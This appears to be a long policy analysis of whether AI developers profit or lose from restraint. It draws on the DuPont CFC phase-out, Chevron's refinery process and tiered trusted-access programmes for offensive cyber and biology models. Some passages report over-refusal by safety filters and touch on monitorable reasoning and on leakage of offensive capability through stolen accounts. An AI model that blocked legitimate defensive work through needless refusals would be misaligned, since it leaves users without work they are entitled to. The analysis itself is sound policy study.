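OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The closest thing to a measurement comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). The cost depends on how long the sprint lasted and what the projects would have earned, and OpenAI would have needed some of the security work anyway.

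Anthropic's revenue doesn't clearly show that restraint cost it sales. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. At that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Mowshowitz calls the result disappointing and says Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI and others. He suggests that users disliked several of the Opus models, that Fable had problems with data retention and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, but he doesn't list restraint as a cause. Others blame a seasonal dip.

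The timing doesn't suggest that restraint was the main cause of Anthropic's slower growth either. Growth slowed between July and September, after Mythos-class models had gone on general sale, not while the company was withholding them. OpenAI paused its training twice in the same quarter and apparently did better. However, pausing training mostly delays products that would have appeared months later, so if either company lost many sales because of the August and September pauses, the loss may not show until 2027.

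As a rough calculation, suppose a six-week delay in training pushed all of Anthropic's future revenue back by six weeks. At 45% growth a quarter, revenue rises by about 19% in six weeks, so at any later date the company would be earning about 16% less than without the delay. On a quarter like the third, that comes to $2.6 billion. This assumes that growth depends entirely on the next model arriving on time, which is surely too pessimistic, because existing models keep selling and improving. But it also leaves out customers who switch to a rival and never return.

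Rivals' gains are also hard to interpret. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, while Anthropic was holding models back. A rise in Google's share of spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many companies' models, would show that Neon was popular, but not that Anthropic's restraint was the reason. Google must have planned the launch long before Amodei's announcement, and a good new model wins customers whether or not a competitor is holding back. Isolating the effect of Anthropic's restraint would require knowing how many of those customers would have chosen the model it withheld.

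The share price is even worse evidence. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, to $106.45, according to WPXI. Scripps News puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth very roughly $200 billion. That is more than ten times the company's third-quarter revenue, and it is hard to believe that starting a training run six weeks late added that much value.

There are better explanations for the share price movement. Tech Trenches says the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces funds that track the indexes to buy. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. The price had also been unstable since the listing on 19 November. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling by about a third. AI shares had dropped in September after similar calls for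 a slowdown, so looking at that week instead would suggest the opposite conclusion.

### Whether restraint comes when it is cheap

Sceptics think companies announce restraint when they have to give up little, and they can point to OpenAI as an example. In September, Sam Altman told employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) points out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had by then left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training would have freed capacity for paying customers, though this doesn't show that Altman's concern was insincere.

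Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the products that bring in this quarter's revenue arrived on schedule. Anthropic mainly delayed a training run that nobody outside the company can see. It chose the original date, announced the new one and will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

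The post concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outside evaluators could also check the dates if Anthropic gave them the access it has promised. The complaint about timing is harder to answer. A company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up as little as possible would wait until it had just released its latest products, then delay a model that was still many months from sale. But a company worried about its next model would also delay it before training, particularly if it feared that someone would steal the weights.

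Sceptics also suspect that companies start to favour slowing down when a rival is catching up. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared in September, during what Mowshowitz describes as a rough patch for the quality of Anthropic's models, and a company that is losing ground benefits from a rule that slows everyone equally. This could explain a call for a shared slowdown, but it can't easily explain why Anthropic delayed its own training, since slowing down alone would put a company that is losing ground further behind. The Mythos delay fits the theory even less well, because Anthropic was ahead when it began and the delay reduced that lead.

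The companies reply that they know what they are giving up and consider it worthwhile, though their leaders have an obvious interest in being believed. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points". He still opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Altman wrote in September that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, but that pacing did not mean stopping (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

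Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a position between the two. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something real in the short term, and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes events force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. That seems right, and it probably applies to OpenAI too. The Mythos delay is good evidence that one developer will give up a valuable lead for a few months without an incident forcing it to. The pauses in August and September are much weaker evidence, because neither company had an attractive alternative.

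Amodei's promise to extend the training delay could be a better test. If Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready in January and a rival has just released a stronger model, Anthropic would give up far more in another six weeks of delay than in the first six.

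## When the firm that holds back owns the substitute

A developer that withholds a capability would lose less if it could sell its customers a safer substitute. It might even gain if its rivals also had to stop selling the dangerous version and had no substitute ready. It would then have a self-interested reason to hold back and to want everyone else to do the same.

### How a company can profit from a restriction

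Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a hazardous product that its rivals also sell. It has developed a safer substitute that costs more to make. If it switches alone, most customers buy the hazardous product from its rivals, and the company earns $40 million. If a law bans the hazardous product, customers have to buy the substitute, and the company earns $130 million. So it won't switch alone, but it will support a ban. If its rivals could make the substitute just as cheaply, competition might cut its profit under the ban to $60 million, and it would oppose the ban.

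Economists call supporting such a ban "raising rivals' costs". Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the loss later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to a company that already meets it.

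A rule may also raise the costs of the company that wants it. The company still gains if the market price rises by more than its own cost per unit. In Salop and Scheffman's model, one large company competes with many small ones. If a rule adds *c* to the small companies' cost of making another unit, and the large company keeps its output constant, the price rises by

*c* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *m*) × *s*))

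Here *m* is the large company's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers purchase *e*% less and the small companies produce *s*% more. Suppose *c* is $10, *m* is 50% and *s* is 1. If *e* is 0.5, the price rises by $5, so the large company gains from any rule that adds less than $5 to its own costs. If *e* is 2, the price rises by only $2. The strategy works best when buyers can't easily do without the product.

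### DuPont and chlorofluorocarbons

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans. CFCs don't burn and aren't very toxic, so they looked like a good example of inherent safety. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

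The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), it lobbied against early regulation but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. In 1975 Johnson Wax said it would drop CFCs from its aerosols, and other large companies followed before the US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Smith (1998) says DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols, while American producers had too much capacity and couldn't raise their prices.

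DuPont was already looking for substitutes. According to Dialogue Earth, it identified one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. That year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its restrictions beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise an industry group to resist the proposal. When the threat of regulation faded, DuPont stopped its research on substitutes. Accounts of how much it had spent on that research differ widely. Smith gives $3 million to $4 million a year from 1974, while Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s.

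British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause serious damage under almost any assumptions. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit on emissions. It said that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough reason to commercialise substitutes, but that with the right incentives DuPont could introduce them in volume in about five years.

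A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required a 50% cut in CFC production by about the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont still opposed going further. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Three weeks later, after an international panel reported unexpectedly large ozone losses, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether but set no date, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. CFCs earned DuPont $600 million a year, only about 2% of its sales.

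DuPont then spent heavily on the alternatives. According to Falkner, its research budget for them was over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million and was making substitutes at eight plants, including the world's largest for HFC-134a. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1991 DuPont executives urged the EPA to move faster. But DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995, and said the American government had asked it to.

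The market for CFC substitutes was smaller than DuPont had planned for. Electronics companies had been its most profitable remaining CFC customers, but many of them didn't wait for a DuPont product. They switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. Congress also taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

### Profit, science or expected regulation

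Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported regulation largely because it expected to make money. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low margins. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill and capital to make them. At five times the price, DuPont's revenue would double even if it sold 60% less. Customers would tolerate the increase because the chemical was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they wouldn't pay it while CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments ending CFC sales.

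Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, disputes part of this story in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). He says that when governments agreed to the 50% cuts, companies had not proved any substitute viable in any major use, and that the important breakthroughs came from early 1988 onwards. American producers had accepted something like a freeze but protested loudly at deeper cuts. He thinks DuPont changed its position in 1986 and 1988 in response to science. He traces the rumour that DuPont had a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at its British rival, ICI. The article appears to be one Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner. By 1997 Maxwell claimed only that DuPont had made limited progress and was confident in its research.

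The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied to Parson in comments quoted in *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011). He pointed to the 1980 patent, to more than 20 patent applications around the time of the treaty, and to the head of DuPont's CFC division, who said in 1988 that "there is an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there." A former lobbyist quoted in the same post recalled that the car industry knew in 1987 that substitutes existed and would cost more and probably work less well. Parson doesn't deny that the chemicals existed, but he argues that nobody had shown they could replace CFCs in practice, and a patented way to make a chemical still needs much more work before a factory can use it.

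Later evidence supports Parson on the order of events. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, finds that the treaty increased research on alternatives. An earlier version reports that patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400% after the signing, compared with patents on molecules with similar uses but no connection to ozone. However, this doesn't reveal DuPont's motives, since a company could support a treaty expecting to beat its rivals in the research that followed.

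Expected regulation probably explains DuPont's behaviour best. In 1980 DuPont already had a patent, and CFCs were already a poor business. If profit from substitutes had been enough, it would have had good reason to favour a ban then, but it fought the EPA and stopped its research. It resumed serious work when regulation again seemed likely. The campaign group NRDC, in *Clean Air Warrior*, says it had sued the EPA and won a settlement that required a decision on CFCs, so American companies risked being the only ones barred from making them. They had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban. DuPont was better off with an international limit than a strict American one, whether or not it made money on substitutes.

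Science was important too, because it made regulation likely. The new findings clearly prompted DuPont's announcement in March 1988, but the company could act within days because it had started moving towards substitutes two years earlier. Its CFC patents had run out in the 1940s, so their expiry was not why it gave up CFCs.

Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, focus more on why some regulations last. They distinguish two situations, named after the social scientists George Stigler and Mancur Olson. In a Stiglerian situation, the regulated companies benefit and the costs are spread thinly over many people, so the companies defend the rule. In an Olsonian one, the costs fall on a few companies, which fight the rule harder than its many beneficiaries defend it. On this account, DuPont's motives in 1986 matter less than the fact that it had eight plants to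 protect by 1993.

### Chevron's ionic liquid

The oil company Chevron developed ISOALKY, an ionic-liquid process that can replace hydrofluoric acid (HF) in refineries. UOP, a subsidiary of Honeywell, licenses it to other refiners. In 2021 Chevron converted the HF unit at its own refinery in Salt Lake City.

Few other refiners adopted Chevron's ionic-liquid process. In 2022 Becht found only one ionic-liquid unit in the United States, producing about 5,000 barrels a day, or less than half a percent of the country's alkylate. Only two of the recent conversions that the Torrance campaigners mentioned in 2026 were in the United States, and those may not have used Chevron's process.

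Chevron might have expected its conversion to influence regulators. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Cato Institute, 2003), by the economist Thomas Lyon, describes how this can work. When DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs, regulators learned that other companies could probably stop at a reasonable cost. An expensive action like that is more believable than lobbying. But Chevron's single unit was less than half the size of an average American HF unit, and it didn't persuade Becht that the technology was proven.

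No federal rule required refiners to replace HF, so they could ignore Chevron's new process. Even a ban on HF might not have helped Chevron much, because refiners could have switched to sulfuric acid instead.

### When the substitute is the next problem

A company that owns a substitute has a reason to promote it whether or not it is the safest option. DuPont had two main kinds of substitute for CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as HFC-134a, contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. Falkner reports that scientists warned as early as 1988 that the most common HCFC might soon be unacceptable. Industry and government officials largely ignored such warnings because they wanted a quick replacement for CFCs that would work in similar equipment.

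DuPont had recently pressed for a faster end to CFCs, and had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, its own transitional product. In 1990 one of its representatives defended HCFCs before Congress, telling it to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace HCFCs in all uses in the near term. Congress restricted them anyway.

Household refrigerators, at least, could be built without HCFCs or HFCs. *The Refrigerator Revolution* describes a proposal in the early 1990s that a failing East German manufacturer build one. The large chemical companies had much less to gain from this design than from selling their own refrigerants.

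The same thing happened with the next generation of chemicals. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in refrigerants called HFOs. In May 2017 its chief executive met the head of the EPA to discuss them. According to The Intercept, Chemours wanted the agency to help it promote HFOs and hold off more environmentally friendly alternatives. Courthouse News reports that Congress later authorised a phase-down of HFCs with wide support from industry.

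Getting rid of CFCs was clearly worthwhile, even with these substitutes. But DuPont's self-interest made it an ally of regulation only until the law covered its own CFC replacement. Lyon warns that regulators who mainly want to help a domestic company may respond to its example with rules that reduce competition and do little for the environment.

### The conditions for self-interested restraint

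Restraint is profitable when the substitute does the same job, the company has a patent or a head start, and a rule closes the market for the hazardous product. DuPont had promising substitute chemicals for years before it had the rule, so its history helps show what difference the rule made.

| Case | Same job? | Protection from rivals | Rule closing the old market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
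| DuPont, 1980 | Unproven, and more expensive | A process patent and early research | Only for aerosols | Stopped its research |
| DuPont, after 1987 | Yes for cooling, but many electronics firms didn't need it | Few companies could build the plants | Yes, in stages | Built plants and sought a faster phase-out |
| Chevron, after 2021 | Yes, on limited experience | Weak, because sulfuric acid was available | No | Few refiners followed |

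A short head start can be enough. In 1989 DuPont expected to begin commercial production of HFC-134a only several months before ICI. Both could still expect good margins because few other companies could enter the market.

### Substitutes for a dangerous capability

In AI, the simplest substitute would be a narrower model, which lacks a dangerous capability but matches its rivals at everything else. It does the same job for customers who never wanted the capability. If a law banned the capability, the narrower model's developer could keep selling while rivals retrained their models. But removing a capability in this way is most feasible for specialised knowledge, such as virology, where few customers are at stake. A model that is much worse at finding software flaws is probably worse at programming too, so it doesn't do the same job. Rivals can also copy the main methods for filtering training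 data and for putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules, because researchers have published them.

A more monitorable model, whose written reasoning is easier to check for misbehaviour, is closer to what DuPont had, because it still does the customer's task, at some extra cost. If a law required readable reasoning, a developer that already had it would gain an advantage over rivals whose models' reasoning was unreadable. However, a readable model is a substitute only for an opaque one. The developer would still have to refuse a criminal's request for software flaws, even if the model's reasoning were perfectly readable. The developer's advantage might also be short-lived, since Anwar and colleagues have published a way to restore monitorability through extra training.

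For software flaws, the best substitute is probably a defensive service, in which the developer runs the model on a bank's code and delivers the repairs instead of letting the bank use the model. Banks mainly want secure software, so the service would meet much the same need, though some banks would refuse to hand over their code. A developer with a good service might well support a ban on selling the capability directly, and would then face accusations of regulatory capture. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would earn $130 million under the ban if rivals had nothing comparable, but only $60 million if they could match its service.

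Rivals could probably match the service before long. It needs a model that is very good at finding flaws, and by Anthropic's own account a Chinese model took about eight months to nearly match Mythos at exploiting them. A developer might keep customers for longer if it knew their code well or had earned their trust. Patents would probably protect it less. A commenter on *Lost in Ozone Again* notes that a patent on a process is weak because a competitor can find another way to make the same thing. Similarly, there are usually several ways to train a model to do a task.

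For dangerous AI capabilities, no developer seems to own a substitute that its strongest rivals couldn't copy. DuPont's experience suggests that a developer could still profit from holding back, because a few companies can share a profitable market if a rule keeps everyone else out. But keeping others out is much easier with refrigerants, which have to be made in a factory, than with open-weight models. A ban on new releases wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded, so customers and criminals could keep using them.

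A defensive service could also repeat the problem with HFCs. The developer would still have the full capability, and someone could still steal it. Once the service was profitable, the developer would have a reason to oppose a law restricting its own use of the model, and little reason to welcome free tools that helped programmers avoid the flaws.

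## Selling restricted capabilities to verified customers

A developer can also sell a dangerous capability only to customers it has checked, such as banks and security firms. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026. These sales recover some of the revenue a developer would lose by withholding the capability from everyone, but neither company appears to have published how much.

### From application to withdrawal

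The developer first needs a way to switch the capability on only for some customers. Usually it filters risky requests, then loosens the filters for approved accounts. Loosening the filters achieves little if the model itself has learned to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test made up of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters and 2.0% without. OpenAI therefore trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95%.

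The developer then checks who the customer is and what they want to do. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Firms that attack clients' systems at the clients' request, to find weaknesses before criminals do, have to offer proof that is hard to fake, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw.

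Approved customers accept OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which allows only authorised security work by the customer's own staff, who can't share or resell their access without OpenAI's written consent. If someone uses the customer's credentials to break these terms and a third party makes OpenAI pay for the damage, the customer has to reimburse OpenAI. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

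After granting a customer access, the developer watches for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps customers' Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt. Anthropic and OpenAI can both end a customer's access at their own discretion, and OpenAI doesn't have to refund the customer. They can cut off access because the models stay on computers that they or their cloud partners control.

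### One model in several grades

Versioning means selling one product in several grades so that customers who value it more pay more. A software company might sell a basic edition that is the professional edition with some features switched off. The basic edition costs just as much to make, but if it had every feature, professionals would buy it instead and the company would lose the higher price.

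Anthropic offers one model in two grades, Fable and Mythos. Fable is the general release. Verified security customers get Mythos in one of three tiers, and the higher tiers have looser filters.

| Grade | Security work allowed | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Finding and fixing flaws in one's own code | No application needed | No limit | – |
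| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

In ordinary versioning, anyone who pays can have the top grade, but OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to the specialised model. Anthropic doesn't charge more for the higher grade. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Mythos 5.2.

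The filters make the general release slightly worse at ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a programming test and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic has been narrowing the restrictions. Since September, Fable has been able to look for software flaws but not to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic estimates that its security filters now interrupt programmers about 60% less often.

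### The programmes in late 2026

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They used Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with up to $100 million in free credits. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October, a note in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that existing members would move to the Specialized tier. Anthropic reviews new applicants for that tier together with the US government.

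OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks and later added stricter ones, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. The program now controls access to Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security models and products. Approved defenders get general-purpose models with fewer filters through Daybreak Blue and models trained for security work through Daybreak Red.

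OpenAI gave Daybreak customers GPT-6 Astra before its broader release in September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. In November, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse them. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which gives no separate number for Red.

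Both companies also sell the results of a restricted model without selling direct access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't give Mythos other instructions. Scans cost the same as ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI's Defense Factory similarly prepares repairs for engineers to review, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Security companies can also build the restricted models into their own products, as described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

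Verified access for biology came later. Fable blocks questions about professional biology and drug development, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* told researchers in those fields that they would have to use the weaker Opus models for now. Anthropic worked with the US government on a Life Sciences Verification Program, which had enrolled its first participants by September and was taking applications when Mythos 5.2 came out. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology filters.

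Drug companies have good reason to apply for access. In laboratory tests that Anthropic commissioned, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. Anthropic hasn't announced a separate price for life scientists or said how many it has approved.

### What the developer gets back

Suppose a developer would earn 100 by selling a capability to everyone. The customers it can verify make up 30% of demand and will pay double, so selling only to them brings in 60. Verification costs 5, which leaves the developer with 55. Restricting sales therefore costs it 45, while withholding the capability from everyone would cost it 100.

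The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a share *v* of demand is verifiable and those customers pay *m* times the open price, the developer keeps

100*vm* − 5

At the ordinary price, it keeps only 25. To lose nothing at double the price, it would need to verify 52.5% of demand.

The calculation also assumes that everyone else buys nothing. In practice, most of them can buy a filtered version. The last two rows below assume they spend 80% as much on it as they would have on the full version.

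| | Verified customers pay | Others pay | Checks cost | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Verified customers only, double price | 60 | 0 | 5 | 55 |
| Verified customers only, ordinary price | 30 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Filtered version for others, ordinary price | 30 | 56 | 5 | 81 |
| Filtered version for others, double price | 60 | 56 | 5 | 111 |

Anthropic's arrangement most resembles the case in which the developer keeps 81, because Mythos and Fable cost the same. But nobody outside the company can put real numbers in that row. The Hindustan Times report on Anthropic's prospectus gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and mentions trusted access only as a safeguard.

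The evidence on whether verified customers will pay more is weak. Mythos Preview cost 2.5 times as much as Fable later did, but it was a new kind of model and may have been expensive to run. The free credits also covered some of the early partners' use. Park (2026), in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Cyber Makes Offensive AI a Premium Product Category*, claims that OpenAI's offensive model also costs 2.5 times as much as its ordinary one. This claim needs confirmation, because OpenAI's announcement of the model gives no price and the site that published the article bills Park as a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer.

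OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, but not what NATO pays. At Mythos 5.2's output price, those tokens would cost $12 million a month, though the actual bill is probably far lower because input tokens are cheaper. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. A customer as big as NATO would add at most about 0.2% to the revenue of a company that size, so trusted access needs many customers to add much revenue.

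### Leakage through customers

A verified customer can still misuse the capability or lose control of it. An employee might sell access, or a criminal might steal a login. The risk grows with the number of users. If each user has a one in 10,000 chance per year of letting an attacker in, 200 organisations with 25 users each will have about one breach every two years on average, while 1,000 firms with 75 users each will have seven or eight a year.

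The developers try to keep that chance small. Red Team customers must confirm that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. The threat of a large bill also gives firms a reason to be careful, but it won't deter a thief using somebody else's account. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customer verification varies by sales channel, which may limit its ability to keep malicious users out.

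A stolen login is arguably much less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close the account. But closing it helps only if the developer notices the theft in time, and an attacker who has already found a flaw can still exploit it. The theft is also harder to notice if the customer is exempt from data retention, because the developer has no stored conversations to review.

Selling only finished results reduces the risk further. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Mythos on their clients' behalf, as long as the clients never prompt the model. But a report of an unrepaired flaw is useful to a criminal, so the seller still has to make sure the customer owns the code.

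### Small firms and poorer countries

Checks favour organisations that already have paperwork. A small penetration-testing firm without an accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, the company also considers a country's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capability or force the customer to hand over access. These concerns are sensible, but they will keep out some honest firms because of where those firms are based. Mythos 5.1 initially went only to organisations in the United States.

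Two companies' checks can also reach opposite decisions about the same customer. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had approved him instantly, while OpenAI had rejected him after he passed its identity check. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

Some approved defenders complain, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2.0% completion rate in OpenAI's test lends this some support. But OpenAI chose requests for advanced attack techniques, so the test doesn't measure how often Blue refuses ordinary defensive work.

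Both companies subsidise defenders who might otherwise lack access. OpenAI has promised essential services $1 billion in cheaper access, training and support through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. People without access can benefit too. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, and prepared patches for 948 potential flaws, at under $1,300 each. A clinic in a poor country gets those patches if it runs Linux and installs updates.

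This reply holds for software that everyone uses, but not for a program that one local bank or water company wrote for itself, which Glasswing partners have no reason to look at. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then covered about 200 organisations.

### Power over who may defend themselves

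Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. They also have a conflict of interest, because they compete with some of the firms they judge. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and it doesn't yet accept applications from firms that want to let their own customers prompt Mythos. That rule has a good safety reason, but a competitor that Anthropic turns down can't easily tell whether safety was the real reason, and can only reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

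Governments can use the same controls. On 12 June the White House banned foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic presumably did this because it couldn't quickly separate users by nationality. Access began to return in early July. A European power company that relies on Mythos therefore depends on the US government as well as Anthropic.

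Having more than one supplier helps customers, because if one company refuses them, another may accept them. Anthropic is more cautious than OpenAI about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, while OpenAI supplies NATO, national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. But competition between the two also weakens restraint, because the company with stricter checks loses business to the one with looser checks. Customers outside the United States also still depend on Washington, since both companies are American.

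### Restricting in order to charge more

In the last row of the revenue example, the developer keeps 111, which is 11 more than it would earn by selling to everyone. It would gain that 11 even if the capability were harmless. A developer in this position has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because the restriction lets it charge professionals double.

Anthropic has shown little sign of this so far. It charges the same for Fable and Mythos, and in September it added the search for software flaws to the general release, even though keeping it behind verification would have made the restricted version more valuable. The free credits are weaker evidence, since companies often give away a new product to attract customers who will pay later.

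A better test will come when an open-weight model offers roughly the same capability to anyone who downloads it. Restricting the capability will then prevent much less harm, and a developer that still reserved it for customers paying double would have a hard time justifying that on safety grounds.

### Why trusted access is an add-on safeguard

Under trusted access, restraint costs the developer less because it keeps the dangerous capability and can sell it to verified customers. Keeping the capability also makes trusted access an add-on safeguard, and its identity checks, contract and monitoring can fail together. For example, a company short of security staff may approve applicants too quickly and read its misuse alerts too late.

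Selling restricted capabilities to verified customers can also lead a developer to build more dangerous models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown flaws and combining them into working attacks, and to refuse less often. It then built GPT-6 Cyber, which it calls a major step up. OpenAI also uses such models for its own security research, but it could hardly have sold them without a way to verify customers. Kletz urged chemical companies to reduce the amount of hazardous material they kept, but profitable sales to verified customers give an AI developer a commercial reason to expand its models' dangerous capabilities.

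That may still be better than the alternatives. A bank's security team can use Mythos now, which it couldn't do if Anthropic had never trained the model or had kept it to itself. A developer that loses 45 by holding back can also keep doing so longer than one that loses 100, especially if its rivals are selling to everybody.

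## Laws that bind every developer alike

A developer that sells a dangerous capability only to verified customers can still lose the rest of the market to a rival that sells it to anyone. A uniform prohibition, a legal ban or limit on a capability that applies to every developer in a market, would stop the rival too. Most AI laws in force at the end of 2026, however, only ban particular uses or require companies to assess and report risks. A prominent proposal for limiting capabilities comes from the head of a company it would regulate.

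### How large the penalty has to be

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two developers, each gained 2 by shipping a dangerous capability, whatever the other did. Suppose a law now imposes a penalty *F* on any developer that ships. If B holds back, A gets 6 − *F* by shipping and 4 by holding back. If B ships, A gets 1 − *F* by shipping and −1 by holding back. Holding back is better in both cases when *F* is above 2. With a penalty of 3, the payoffs are:

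| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| A ships | 3, −1 | −2, −2 |

Under the law, both developers hold back and get 4 each, instead of the 1 each they got without it, and neither is ever penalized. So each has a reason to support a law under which it could be punished.

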